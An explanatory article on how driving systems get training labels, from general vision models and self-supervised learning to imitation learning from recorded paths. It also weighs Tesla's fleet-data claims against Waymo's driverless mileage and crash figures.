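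The pattern of errors is more believable because it matches the weak results for small objects in traffic. Gemini found 83 percent of large objects and 42 percent of small ones, compared with 96 and 76 percent for the trained detector. Gemini's accuracy also depended on how common an object was online. It found 79 percent of popular consumer products, 48 percent of less common ones and 30 percent of specialised equipment such as underwater inspection robots. The trained detector found none of these because it had no classes for them. Google and OpenAI have since replaced both general models, so the percentages are out of date.

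The price per image is a poor guide to whether a general vision model is practical for a car. An hour of driving with eight cameras produces 288,000 images, which would cost $72 to label at Gemini's rate. But Gemini took 0.29 seconds per image, in which time a car at 50 kilometres an hour travels four metres, and the car would need a reliable connection to a distant server. Labelling one image in 200 offline with the same model would cost 36 cents, and the main expense would then be finding and correcting its mistakes.

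### Labels that explain a driving decision

Some driving systems also train on written explanations, such as "slow down because a cyclist is moving around a parked van". Writing one takes far longer than drawing a box, because the labeller has to watch footage from several cameras, identify the object that matters and describe how it affects the car.

NVIDIA offers Alpamayo 2 Super, an open model with 34 billion parameters, for this kind of work. It takes in video from up to seven cameras and generates a structured explanation for selected moments, with 2D boxes around the objects it mentions. By default it also receives the path the car then took, another use of hindsight that lets it explain a known decision instead of predicting one. If the recording has no later path, the model can predict one and explain that, but a wrong prediction then produces a wrong label with a plausible explanation.

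On 8,000 of NVIDIA's own clips, the explanations scored 0.652 for similarity to experts' explanations, compared with 0.450 for those of Qwen3-VL, a general model of about the same size. Another NVIDIA model judged the similarity. The company doesn't say how similar two experts' explanations would be, so it is hard to tell whether 0.652 is good. It also gives the same two numbers for a different task, answering questions about driving scenes, so one pair may be a mistake.

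NVIDIA says the model can shorten labelling from months to days but reports no timing test. It gives clearer evidence that the model can locate objects. When the model answered questions about a scene, the boxes it drew overlapped the correct ones by 71 percent on average, compared with 17 percent for Qwen3-VL. A reviewer can therefore usually see which object an explanation refers to, such as a particular cyclist, and catch a wrong explanation more easily. The licence lets other companies train smaller commercial models on these labels, so they don't have to build their own labelling model.

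### What people still do

A company that uses a general model still has to define what each label means for its product. Labellers interpreted some phrases in SAM 3's training data differently, such as whether "mirror" includes the frame. If half the examples follow each interpretation, the model minimises its loss by giving both outlines a confidence of 50 percent. Meta added a component that learns two interpretations separately and picks one, which cut overlapping outlines by 15 percent. This makes the output more consistent, but a carmaker still has to decide whether somebody pushing a bicycle counts as a rider.

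People also correct the software's mistakes, and this work gets harder as the software improves. For video, Meta sent labellers mainly crowded clips in which tracking had failed, and people verified every label. The share of examples that need a person can therefore fall much faster than the cost of labelling.

Test sets still need people who haven't seen the model's answers. For its main image test, Meta had three people label each image-phrase pair independently, without seeing SAM 3's proposals. Only the phrases chosen to fool the model had a single human label, because three would have cost too much. Setting up the software also requires human test labels. Without them, Griffin and colleagues couldn't have known that a confidence level of 0.2 works better than 0.8.

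A test set can be far smaller than a training set. If a detector misses about 5 percent of riders, measuring that rate to within one percentage point, with 95 percent confidence, takes

1.96² × 0.05 × 0.95 / 0.01² ≈ 1,800 riders

Labelling 1,800 riders would take 25 hours at COCO's rate of about 50 seconds to find, name and box an object, or 75 hours in total if three people label each rider. The search would take longer than it did for COCO, because riders are rarer in street video than typical objects are in COCO. The team would also need 1,800 riders for each condition it wanted to measure separately, such as night or rain.

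## Can a system learn to see or drive without human labels?

Labelling a few thousand riders for a test set is practical, but training has usually needed far more labels, whether made by people or software. Researchers can avoid most of that work in two ways. They can let a model learn general visual features from ordinary photographs, then train it for a particular task with a small labelled set. Or they can train a system to copy the path a human driver took, using the recorded path as the label.

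### Learning from photographs alone

In self-supervised learning, the training targets come from the data itself. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) describes a Meta model with 6.7 billion parameters that learned from photographs without class names, boxes or captions. Software cuts two large crops and eight small ones from each photograph. A student network is trained to produce the same output for a small crop as a teacher network produces for a large one. If the small crop shows a wheel and the large one shows most of a bus, the student can match the teacher only by learning that such wheels belong to buses.

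The description is a list of probabilities over a large number of categories that nobody has named. The loss is similar to the one for labelled training, with the teacher's probabilities in place of the label:

loss = −Σ (teacher's probability × ln of student's probability)

If the teacher gives two categories 0.8 and 0.2 and the student gives each 0.5, the loss is 0.69. It falls to its minimum of 0.50 when the student matches the teacher. The teacher starts out no better trained than the student. *How to Build Robust, Scalable Models for GSV-Based Indicators in Neighborhood Research* (2026) explains that the teacher's parameters are a running average of the student's. The two therefore improve together. They could also match perfectly by giving every photograph the same description, but they would learn nothing that way, so the training method pushes the descriptions to spread out over the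 categories.

A second loss trains the student to predict the teacher's description of small patches of the photograph that are hidden from the student. This helps the model learn where things are as well as what they are. In long training runs, however, Siméoni and colleagues found that after about 200,000 steps the model got worse at marking out regions, even as its classification kept improving. They fixed this by penalising the student when the similarities between patches drifted from those in an earlier version of the model.

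People didn't label the photographs, but their choices about which kinds to include improved the results. The team started with 17 billion Instagram images and used software to select 1.689 billion that covered different subjects evenly. The team also added images resembling those in existing datasets, and a tenth of the training batches came from ImageNet, without its labels. In a shorter training run, accuracy at recognising plant and animal species was 70.1 percent with the unselected images and 87.0 percent with the final mixture.

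### Learning from captions

People write captions on the web for readers, so training on them adds no labelling cost. *Generative Models* (2026) describes CLIP, which trains one network on images and another on text. Each network turns its input into a list of numbers, and training makes the lists for a photograph and its own caption more alike than those for mismatched pairs.

Suppose a batch contains three photographs with their captions, and the photograph of a bus scores 2 for similarity with its own caption and 1 and 0 with the other two. The model's probability for the right caption is

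e² / (e² + e¹ + e⁰) ≈ 0.67

The loss is −ln 0.67, or about 0.41. The same calculation then runs from each caption to the three photographs. Real batches are much larger, and one of Meta's caption-trained models used about 131,000 pairs at a time.

The trained model can classify photographs without any labelled examples for the task. A user writes sentences such as "a photo of a bus" and "a photo of a van", and the model picks the one whose numbers are most similar to the photograph's.

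### How much a few labels can do

Using the class names, a small version of *SigLIP 2* (2025), a model trained on captions, correctly sorted 78.2 percent of ImageNet's validation images into 1,000 classes. A classifier trained on ten labelled images per class, or 10,000 in total, correctly sorted 72.1 percent. The class names were more useful than 10,000 labels in this case because they let the model use what it had learned from captions.

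The next table shows results using the full set of labels for each task. Siméoni and colleagues left the models unchanged and trained only a simple classifier on the models' output. ObjectNet contains deliberately difficult photographs, and the Cityscapes column gives the overlap between predicted and true regions.

| Model | First trained on | ImageNet | ObjectNet | Cityscapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
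| DINOv3 | Photographs only | 88.4 | 79.0 | 81.1 |
| SigLIP 2 | Captions | 89.1 | 78.6 | 64.8 |
| Perception Encoder | Captions | 89.3 | 80.2 | 61.1 |
| Best supervised model | Class labels | 89.5 | 74.3 | – |

On ImageNet, DINOv3 scores about a point below the best supervised model, which trained on billions of labelled images, though the test procedures differed slightly. On street scenes, DINOv3 is well ahead of the caption-trained models, probably because a caption describes the whole photograph and rarely mentions details such as where the kerb ends. A simple classifier on top of DINOv3's features was enough for these results, but the ImageNet classifier learned from more than a million labels, so the results don't show that a few labels would be enough.

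The best scores also required many labels. On ADE20K, a dataset of varied scenes in 150 classes, DINOv3 scored 55.9 with the simple classifier. It matched the record of 63.0 only with an added 927-million-parameter component that was trained on labelled images from three datasets. Its COCO detector, which scored 66.1, was trained first on the labelled boxes of Objects365 and then on those of COCO.

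Without labels, an algorithm that groups similar patches found an object correctly in 66 percent of the photographs in one Pascal VOC set and 55 percent of a COCO set. It couldn't name the objects, and the team had to search for the algorithm's best setting, which is hard without some labelled images. Estimating distance worked better, using a component trained on computer-generated scenes, where every distance is known exactly. On KITTI's street scenes, the component's average error was 7.3 percent after adjusting for scale.

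A company can therefore get much of its geometry and most of its general visual features without labelling anything, but it still needs labels to teach the model the company's own class definitions.

### The driver's path as the label

In imitation learning for driving, the target is the path the car took next. Sensors record it automatically, so an hour of video at ten images a second supplies 36,000 labelled examples. In the formula for the size of a training set, the cost per label drops almost to zero, and the limit becomes the number of useful recordings. This is a large part of the appeal of end-to-end driving, in which one network turns camera images into a path. Tesla has also adopted this approach.

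*Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, a paper from NVIDIA, measures how much a driving model improves with more recordings. NVIDIA trained a model with 18.4 million parameters on sets that doubled in size from 16 to 8,192 hours, with driving from more than ten countries. The model received one image from the front camera, the car's current speed and acceleration, and a command such as "turn", which software derived from a map. It predicted 15 positions of the car over the next three seconds. The main measure of path error was the distance between the last predicted position and the true one, on roads that weren't in the training set.

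With 8,192 hours, the average error was 0.91 metres. If the error with 16 hours counts as 1, the fitted curve is

path error = 0.543 + 1.358 × hours^(−0.396)

At 8,192 hours, this gives a total error of 0.581, of which 0.543 is the floor and 0.038 can still be removed. The removable part is only 6.6 percent of the total, so cutting the total error by 1 percent requires cutting the removable part by about 15 percent.

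| Cut in total path error | Share of the removable error | Additional hours | Total, compared with 8,192 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15% | 4,000 | 1.5 times |
| 3% | 46% | 29,000 | 4.5 times |
| 5% | 76% | 273,000 | 34 times |

According to this curve, no amount of driving data would cut the error by 7 percent. The curve levels off at an error equivalent to about 0.85 metres. Some of that error is probably unavoidable, because two good drivers in the same place may choose different speeds and the model can predict only one path.

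The hours in the table are rough and probably too low. The team fitted curves to results from up to 2,048 hours and predicted that 4,793 hours would be enough to reach an error that actually took 8,192.

The minimum amount of data needed also depends on the model's size. A version with 31.5 million parameters matched the smaller model's best result with about 3,000 hours of driving, or 63 percent less data. For lane changes, it needed 78 percent less. A company with the smaller model and 8,192 hours of data would do better to enlarge the model than to collect more driving data.

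The average error also mostly reflects lane keeping, which makes up 91.8 percent of the data. Turns and lane changes are harder but make up 5.2 and 3 percent, so 8,192 hours include only about 250 hours of lane changes. The error was 0.88 metres for lane keeping, 1.54 for lane changes and 1.73 for turns. In a test with 512 hours of data, two side cameras improved turns and lane changes by 4 to 5 percent but made almost no difference to the overall score.

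### When a better path isn't better driving

NVIDIA's team then let the models drive in a simulator on two stretches of highway with little traffic, and measured how far each got before leaving the road. The distance increased up to 256 hours of training data and then levelled off at about one kilometre, even though the fitted path error fell by another 16 percent between 256 and 8,192 hours. The team also tried altering the training images to resemble the simulator's and enlarging the part of the model that plans the path, but neither changed this result. The test covered only two highway scenarios, but a car that leaves an almost empty road about once every kilometre is far from usable.

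The path error in such tests measures the model's next move from a position that a human driver reached. *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026) explains that when the model drives, its own small mistakes can take the car into situations the human never demonstrated, where it makes larger ones. Good drivers rarely let the car drift towards the verge, so there are few recordings of someone steering back from it, and another thousand hours of good driving would add few more.

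*LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested six published driving models on ordinary turns at junctions. On NAVSIM, a popular benchmark that scores short plans made from recorded situations, the four models with a score planned 86 to 95 percent of turns successfully. But when all six drove by themselves in three realistic simulators, they completed 36 percent of turns on average, and no model completed more than 68 percent in any simulator. A replay of the human driving passed 88 to 100 percent. In about one failure in ten, the model caused a collision with another vehicle. More often, the car left the road or hit something beside it.

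In tests on three driving models, rotating the car 4 degrees towards a model's weak side as it entered the junction caused failures in a fifth to a third of the turns that the model had otherwise passed. Moving the car 5 centimetres sideways caused one failure in 176 runs. A car that points 4 degrees off course drifts about 7 centimetres for every metre it travels, or about a metre over a 15-metre junction, unless it corrects its direction. Rotating the models' planned paths by the car's heading error made 36 of 71 failed turns succeed, while rotating them by the same angle in a random direction made only three succeed.

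A method called DAgger lets the model drive, has a teacher provide the right action in each situation it reaches, and trains the model on those answers. In a simulator, the teacher can be a program with access to the position of every object. Gao and colleagues applied DAgger to a lane-keeping model from the open-source driver-assistance project openpilot. Training on ordinary driving logs first raised the share of turns it completed successfully from 19 to 51 percent, and DAgger then raised it to 76 percent. Over both stages, the share also rose in the two simulators the model hadn't trained in, from 11 to 56 percent in one and from 3 to 47 percent in the other.

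Simply adding examples of recovery worked less well. The model corrected 23 of 27 deliberate disturbances, compared with 14 for a model trained equally long without the new examples. But it didn't complete more turns when driving by itself. Recovery examples chosen by the developers may not match the mistakes the model makes.

### Waymo's half a million hours

Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, used a much larger Waymo dataset containing only driving by the company's human safety drivers. They give its size as about 500,000 hours in one place and 447,000 in another. They trained 84 models with between 900,000 and 118 million parameters to predict the next 11 seconds of movement for eight road users at once.

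Waymo looked for the best balance between model size and number of training examples at each of seven amounts of computing. The best model size grew with computing to the power 0.63, and the best number of examples to the power 0.44. For a team with ten times the computing, the best choice is a model about 4.3 times as large, trained on 2.8 times as many examples. Waymo summarises this as model size growing 1.5 times as fast as the data.

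That doesn't necessarily make data less important than model size, because the best models were about 50 times smaller than language models trained with the same computing, and so needed far more examples for their size. Baniodeh and colleagues think this is partly because most driving is repetitive, so a model has to see a lot of it to learn the less common situations. The small size also suits a car's limited computer.

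Waymo's models, unlike NVIDIA's, also got better at driving in simulation as they grew. The team ran 30-second scenarios and counted a failure if the car caused a collision or made much more or much less progress than the human driver had. Failures fell steadily with more computing. Two of the three failure conditions compare the car with the human driver, so the measure is closer to path error than NVIDIA's distance between failures is. Waymo also enlarged the models and the training data together, while NVIDIA mostly varied the data. No experiment has yet shown which of these differences matters most.

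Waymo's models received no camera images, only the positions, speeds and sizes of road users, the lines of the road and the state of the traffic lights, from a perception system that already worked. The study is evidence that a system can learn to drive from recorded paths once it has working perception, but Waymo's perception models have learned from human labels.

The study also found that models trained only on the paths of road users around Waymo's cars could predict the cars' own movements reasonably well. Ten miles of this observed driving helped training as much as two to three miles of Waymo's own driving. Waymo's sensors recorded all of these observations, so video from other sources may be less useful per mile.

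### What a path doesn't teach

If a pedestrian waits on the pavement and the driver continues straight ahead, the recorded path is the same as if nobody were there, so a model trained to predict that path has the same loss whether or not it detects the pedestrian. Only recordings in which the driver slowed down or swerved link the path to the pedestrian, and even then the model has to learn which object in the image caused the reaction. A labelled box would show the model where the pedestrian is, whether or not the driver reacted.

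The car's own motion is an easy clue to where it will go next, because a car going straight at 50 kilometres an hour will probably still be doing so a second later. On the second version of NAVSIM, a planner that received only information about the car itself scored 64.0, compared with 86.1 for one of the best camera-based models. *DriveMLP* (2026) refers to an imitation system whose driving in simulation got worse by nearly 10 percentage points when it received more information about the car's motion. NVIDIA's team left out the car's past positions for this reason.

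Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, looked inside an imitation model to see what it had learned about other vehicles. They trained it on up to about 80,000 nine-second scenes from a public Waymo dataset, again using tracks of vehicles instead of images. Its driving in simulation improved little after about 20,000 scenes, or 50 hours. A model that learned by trial and error in the simulator had far fewer collisions after 10,000 scenes, so the tracks contained enough information to drive better.

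The team then trained simple classifiers to read the future positions of other vehicles from the model's internal numbers. Before a collision, the other vehicle showed up clearly only in the last ten steps, or one second, which was usually too late to avoid the crash. The model also left the road more often when the team removed all other vehicles, although an empty road should be easier. It had apparently learned to infer where the road goes from surrounding traffic. Still, the model did use its information about other vehicles when planning, since changing its internal prediction for one of them changed the planned path in 36 of 59 cases.

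### Predicting the next image

A model can also learn about its surroundings without labels by predicting images as well as the path. Li, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *DriveVLA-W0*, argue that large driving models suffer from a "supervision deficit", meaning too little training signal for their size. They trained models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on paths of six positions, or 12 numbers each, whereas even a small image of 256 by 144 pixels contains over 110,000 numbers. Many of those numbers are predictable from their neighbours, but training a model to predict where a cyclist will appear in the next image encourages it to detect the cyclist.

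They tested this with two kinds of model on sets of 70,000, 700,000 and 70 million images from a company's own driving data. The table shows how much image prediction reduced the average path error and the collision rate compared with training on the path alone. A minus sign means the result got worse.

| Training images | Path error, first model | Path error, second model | Collisions, first model | Collisions, second model |
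|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70,000 | 3.6% | 19.9% | 2.7% | 12.2% |
| 700,000 | −3.6% | 5.4% | 8.0% | −11.0% |
| 70 million | 28.8% | 3.7% | 19.7% | 15.9% |

Li, Shang and colleagues conclude that image prediction makes additional data more valuable. The first model's results fit this conclusion, since without image prediction its path error barely improved between 700,000 and 70 million images. But image prediction improved the second model's path error less as the data grew. At the largest data size, both models had fewer collisions with image prediction. This result is more important than the path error, but the test set had only 100 scenarios.

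Without image prediction, the first model also had a larger path error on the full set (1.48 metres) than a conventional network with 50 million parameters (1.26 metres). A very large model can therefore make poor use of a very large dataset if it learns only from the path.

### Why testing still needs labels

Suppose a driver passes a cyclist with a metre to spare. A model that plans a path half a metre further from the cyclist has a path error of half a metre, and so does a model that plans to pass half a metre closer, which could be dangerous. Telling the two apart requires the cyclist's position, which is a label. The simulated tests above also need labels, because they count collisions and departures from the road, and somebody or something has to mark the vehicles and the edges of the road first.

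Labels also help explain a failure. If a car doesn't slow down for a pedestrian, it may have missed the person, misjudged where the person was going, or made a bad plan despite knowing both. The recorded path doesn't show which of these happened. Jeon and colleagues could investigate these cases only because their dataset gave the position of every vehicle at every moment. Offline software had produced those positions, so a team doesn't have to draw all such labels by hand.

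The labelled test set also has to grow as the system improves. The 1,800 labelled riders that were enough for a miss rate of 5 percent are too few once the rate falls to 0.5 percent. To measure that rate to within a tenth of a percentage point, the team needs

1.96² × 0.005 × 0.995 / 0.001² ≈ 19,000 riders

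## Does Tesla's fleet give it a data advantage?

Tesla says its customers in the United States own more than three million of its cars and drive them over 30 billion miles a year by hand. *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Waymo's driverless taxis covered 50.7 million miles in the second quarter of 2026, a rate of about 200 million a year. Tesla's supporters argue that customers' cars encounter more kinds of road, weather and accident than any test fleet could, and that rivals cannot obtain the same recordings.

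Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has also said that the recordings come with their own labels. Electrek's *Tesla releases new footage of auto labeling tool for its self-driving effort* quotes him as saying that drivers are "labeling reality" as they steer, and that Tesla has "orders of magnitude more than everyone else combined".

42HOW's *Analysis of Automatic Annotation*, an article from a Chinese car site that favours Tesla, estimated that by the end of 2019 Tesla would have nearly 700,000 cars with cameras all round, driving 700 million miles a month. Waymo had 600 cars, and all the companies testing in the United States together had fewer than 1,400. Even driving nonstop at 70 miles an hour, those 1,400 cars would have covered only a tenth of Tesla's distance.

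The article then argued that ten times as much data doubles accuracy, citing research by the Chinese company Baidu, probably the learning curves of Hestness and colleagues. Those curves show how error falls as the number of labelled examples grows, so unlabelled miles don't count towards the tenfold increase.

### What a thousand labellers could cover

According to 42HOW, sceptics made a similar point at the time, saying that labelling every mile of the fleet's video by hand would cost more than any company could afford.

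At the rates given earlier, drawing rough outlines on one image in 200 from an hour of driving with eight cameras takes 168 worker hours. A thousand people working 2,000 hours a year could label about 11,900 hours of driving in a year. If Tesla's cars averaged 30 miles an hour, the 2019 fleet drove that many hours every 22 minutes. Waymo's 600 cars could have recorded the same amount by driving 20 hours each. Both companies had far more video than they could label by hand, so Tesla's additional miles would not have enlarged its training set.

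### Tesla's three replies

Tesla's first reply is that its cars upload selectively, using triggers to save only the clips likely to be useful. The fleet therefore provides better examples to label, even if the number of labels stays the same. The advantage could be large for rare events. Something that happens once in 10 million miles would happen to Tesla's American owners about 3,000 times a year and to Waymo's taxis about 20 times. A trigger that caught only 30% of Tesla's cases would still find about 900 a year.

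This answers the objection for events that somebody has thought to look for, though the clips still need labels. Simulation also reduces the value of the search, because a company that can generate rare scenes convincingly has less need to find hundreds of real ones. According to Full Stack Economics, Musk said in 2019 that simulation couldn't capture the strange things that happen on real roads. Two years later, a Tesla engineer argued that the company needed simulation for those cases, and showed a moose walking through a busy junction and a family running along a motorway.

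The second reply is that software can label data automatically, in some cases from the driver's behaviour. If a car passes over a stretch of road without hitting anything, software can label that stretch as free space. 42HOW describes a 2018 study in which labels made partly in this way were 98 percent as accurate as manual ones. Whether a car stops at a junction or drives through also suggests whether the light is red or green, although drivers also stop at green lights when there is a queue ahead.

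Better tools for labellers were not enough by themselves. Tesla said in 2021 that its tools made labellers 100 times as productive as they would be labelling every frame from all eight cameras by hand. At the earlier rate for rough outlines, labelling each hour of driving would still take 336 worker hours, so a thousand people could label about 6,000 hours of driving a year. Electrek wrote that Tesla was leaving a lot of good data unused even with thousands of labellers.

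The offline pipeline that followed removes most of the human work, which resolves the objection about cost. But it also adds the labelling software's mistakes to the data, and it needs human labels to start with. Tesla's Andrej Karpathy credited the networks that fed the pipeline to a clean labelled dataset of more than 100,000 examples. Tesla was also not the only company with the idea. Kyle Vogt, then president of the driverless-car company Cruise, was already predicting that competitors would crush any company that depended on manual labelling.

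The third reply is end-to-end driving, which comes closest to Musk's description. Tesla's *Article 39*, a dashboard prepared for European regulators, describes a neural network that imitates "high quality and safe driving from humans". The recorded path is the label, so nearly every mile could in principle be used for training.

This almost fully answers the objection about labelling costs, but it doesn't show that every mile helps. In NVIDIA's imitation experiment, most of the remaining path error would have persisted no matter how many hours of data the team added. Tesla also has to decide which driving is good enough to copy. And Musk's phrase is too broad, because a driver who drives past a waiting pedestrian labels the path but not the pedestrian.

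Tesla's fleet supplies one kind of example that ordinary human driving lacks. When customers take over from the company's driver-assistance system, they show what to do in a situation that the system's own driving led to. The DAgger method creates such examples on purpose. A takeover can still be hard to interpret, since the driver may have been correcting a mistake or just wanted to park.

### Miles driven, uploaded and used in training

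Most of the mileage figures in this dispute are for miles driven. They include the 30 billion miles that Americans drive by hand each year, and the total for Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, the driver-assistance system that steers, brakes and changes lanes while the owner watches the road. Carscoops reported that when the FSD total reached 10.03 billion miles, 3.7 billion of them were in cities and the cars were adding about 29 million a day. By July 2026 the total had passed 12 billion.

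A company can't store video of all this driving on its servers. Even if compression shrank the 1.8 terabytes from each hour a hundredfold, a year of manual driving in the United States would fill 18 exabytes, or 18 billion gigabytes. At the price assumed earlier, storing it would cost $360 million a month.

The uploads Tesla has described are much smaller. In 2021 it spoke of one million ten-second clips for one project and 2.5 million labelled clips for its effort to remove radar. If the clips in the second set were the usual 45 seconds to a minute long, they totalled 31,000 to 42,000 hours, or roughly a million miles. These are minimum figures for uploads at that time, since Tesla may also have received clips that it didn't label. Basenor, which sells Tesla accessories, says in its post *Tesla FSD Now 2x Safer Than Manual Driving Across 12B Miles* that owners can also send a clip when the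 car does something unexpected.

"Fleet data" can also mean measurements of how people drive, rather than video. Tesla's *Previous Safety Score Versions* describes a formula, based on more than 22 billion miles, that predicts an owner's collisions from hard braking, late-night driving and similar measurements. A network couldn't learn to recognise a cyclist from such measurements.

Tesla has given two vague figures for the miles used in training. In November 2025 it said that its fleet trained on ">100 years of data", according to Tesla North's *Tesla Adds Real-Time FSD Miles Counter With Big Safety Claims* (2025). In July 2026 Ashok Elluswamy, now Tesla's head of AI, said in a post relayed by Basenor that the training data amounted to more than 1,000 lifetimes of driving.

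Companies differ on how many miles make a lifetime of driving. In *Article 39*, Tesla equates 6.5 billion miles with over 6,000 lifetimes, or about 1.1 million miles each. Hawkins reports that Waymo has used 850,000 miles. A thousand lifetimes would then be 0.85 to 1.1 billion miles, or 3 to 4 percent of what American Tesla owners drive by hand in a year.

If the earlier figure meant 100 years of continuous driving, it was 876,000 hours, or about 26 million miles at 30 miles an hour. Either the training set grew more than thirtyfold in eight months or the two figures measure different things. Waymo's 2025 planning study used about 500,000 hours, so Tesla's set was less than twice as large by the earlier figure and 60 to 70 times as large by the later one. Waymo's set also contained tracks of road users instead of images, so even a precise ratio would compare different kinds of data.

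### Musk's ten billion miles

In January 2026 Musk wrote that "roughly 10 billion miles of training data is needed" for safe unsupervised driving, according to CleanTechnica's *Does Tesla Need Another Year of Self-Driving Training?* (2026). Electrek noted that his earlier figure was 6 billion miles.

Commentators measured the new target against the FSD total, which was nearly 6 billion miles at the end of September 2025 but counts miles driven with FSD, not miles used for training. If Musk literally meant training miles, a training set of about a billion miles had reached only a tenth of the target in July 2026.

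The 10-billion-mile figure has been a poor guide under either interpretation. Tesla began driverless taxi rides in January 2026, before FSD had reached that total. When it did, customers' cars still needed a driver's supervision, and Carscoops saw no sign that this was about to change. Electrek doubts that reaching any mileage total will make the cars autonomous, because some data are more valuable than others and the remaining failures occur in rare situations. The learning curves support that view, since they show no threshold.

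### Waymo's case for fewer, richer miles

In *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), Waymo also says that it improves by learning from its fleet, but it puts more weight on the kind of miles its cars drive than on the number. Each car has cameras, lidar, and radar that can detect objects through rain or fog. A detailed map describes the road in advance, so the onboard computer can focus on what has changed.

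The car uses data from these sensors while driving, and the labelling software uses it afterwards. Waymo's offline system has labelled 169,000 hours of driving for one detection study alone, at least four times as much driving as in the 2.5 million clips Tesla described in 2021. Another Waymo program, the Critic, searches road and simulated driving for poor behaviour. Engineers use what it finds to choose recordings, then label them automatically, retrain the models and test the retrained models in simulation.

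Waymo's most direct reply to Tesla is that there is "no substitute for actual fully autonomous miles". A human driver may correct a problem before anyone notices it. If the system is slow to react to a merging lorry and the driver brakes first, the slow reaction is never recorded as a failure. Without a driver, the system has to handle the consequences of its own decisions, and the recording shows whether it recovered.

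The argument is plausible, but it favours the route that Waymo has already taken. Waymo also concludes from its 200 million miles that cameras aren't enough. But its cars used all three kinds of sensor on those miles, so although the record shows that the combination works, we can't tell from it how cameras alone would have done.

Waymo also objects to relying on a single end-to-end network. Srikanth Thirumalai, its head of onboard software, told Axios that even the best AI models still hallucinate and that a car can't undo a mistake by restarting (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026). Waymo therefore has a separate system check each planned path against physical limits and traffic laws. If that system prevents crashes, it improves Waymo's results for a reason mostly unrelated to how many miles the company recorded.

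### Driverless service in late 2026

Tesla started taxi rides with supervisors in June 2025 and removed the supervisors from some cars in January 2026. Its first robotaxi safety report covers 4.99 million kilometres (3.1 million miles) in seven cities in Texas, Florida and California up to 18 October 2026, according to DoNews' *特斯拉发布无人驾驶网约车首份安全报告* (2026), a short item on a Chinese technology site. The Cybercab, a two-seat taxi without a steering wheel or pedals, joined the service in September.

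By the end of June, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in the San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It opened its Houston service to everyone in August. The table's weekly figures come from Lambert, and its Texas registrations come from 凤凰网's *单日新增200辆，Cybercab在特斯拉得州Robotaxi车队占比超一半* (2026), a Chinese news report.

| Measure | Tesla | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
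| Total driverless miles | 3.1 million, to 18 October | 271.3 million, to 30 June |
| Driverless miles a week | 558,000, best week to mid-October | 3.9 million, average for April to June |
| Vehicles in the whole fleet | Over 1,300, December | Over 3,000, February |
| Driverless vehicles registered in Texas, 17 November | 1,507 | 1,321 |

The fleet sizes come from different months and kinds of source. Waymo confirmed the number in Ashraf (2026), *Alphabet’s Waymo Breaches Fresh Milestone*, while the number for Tesla comes from Robotaxi Tracker, a site that combines public records with reports from volunteers. A registered car also isn't necessarily carrying passengers. Hale (2026), in *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas*, reports that Tesla had registered 1,107 Cybercabs in the state by late November, but riders had logged only 518 of them.

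A selective comparison can put Tesla ahead of Waymo. In October a chart showed Tesla leading in Austin, with 438,000 driverless miles in a week against Waymo's 406,000, and Musk replied that it "was never a real contest". Lambert points out that the chart compared Tesla's latest and best week with Waymo's average for the spring, because Waymo publishes its mileage about three months after each quarter ends. Across all cities, Waymo drove seven times as far as Tesla, and its Phoenix, Bay Area and Los Angeles services each drove more than Tesla's whole network.

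Tesla is growing quickly, however. In July it reported 380,000 miles without supervision (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*), and in early September it reported a million. On 2 December it announced 10 million "autonomous miles". Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, notes that Tesla didn't say whether this includes supervised driving. If it doesn't, the fleet averaged over a million miles a week after mid-October, about twice its earlier record. That is possible with so many new cars, but supervised miles may well make up part of the total.

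### What the crash figures can tell apart

Waymo's taxis had 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. For crashes with a serious injury or a death, the rates were 0.01 and 0.21. Waymo did the analysis itself, but it used crashes that companies must report to the federal road safety agency, and it lists the reports so other researchers can repeat the analysis. The human rates are less certain. They exclude freeways, and Waymo raised the rate for all injury crashes to account for those not reported to the police.

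Tesla reported no injuries, no airbag deployments and no collisions with pedestrians or cyclists in its 3.1 million miles. It estimated that human drivers would have had nine injury crashes over the same distance. If that estimate is right and crashes are independent, a service that crashed as often as human drivers would have about a one in 8,000 chance (e⁻⁹) of having no injury crashes. The result is therefore good evidence that the service did better than Tesla's human benchmark.

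A distance of 3.1 million miles is too short to rank the two companies. At Waymo's rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, a fleet would have about 2.1 injury crashes on average over that distance, and would have none about one time in eight (e⁻²·¹ ≈ 0.12). For serious injuries, the distance is too short even for a comparison with human drivers, who would be expected to have fewer than one such crash.

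Critics have used counts of all robotaxi crashes, including minor bumps that companies must report but human drivers rarely take to the police. EVXL's *Tesla's Austin Robotaxis Crash Every 57,000 Miles* (2026) counted 14 crashes in an estimated 800,000 miles by February and compared this with one police-reported crash about every 500,000 miles for human drivers, which exaggerates the difference. A fairer count is difficult because Tesla had redacted its description of every crash as confidential business information, while Waymo and several others published theirs.

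The Cybercab's early record has the same problem. It had eight crashes in its first two months (Loynds, 2026, *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*). According to Webtekno's Turkish report, *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi*, four happened in driverless service at about 8 kilometres an hour or less. The two crashes with injuries happened during faster tests with a driver on board.

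The sample for FSD in customers' cars is far larger, with 715 major collisions in 3.6 billion miles by November 2025, or about one every five million miles. But a person was supervising, so the rate reflects the driver and the software together. Tesla also acknowledges in *Article 39* that its comparisons with manual driving don't control for traffic, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the situation. If owners switch FSD off in heavy rain, for example, the comparison is biased in FSD's favour.

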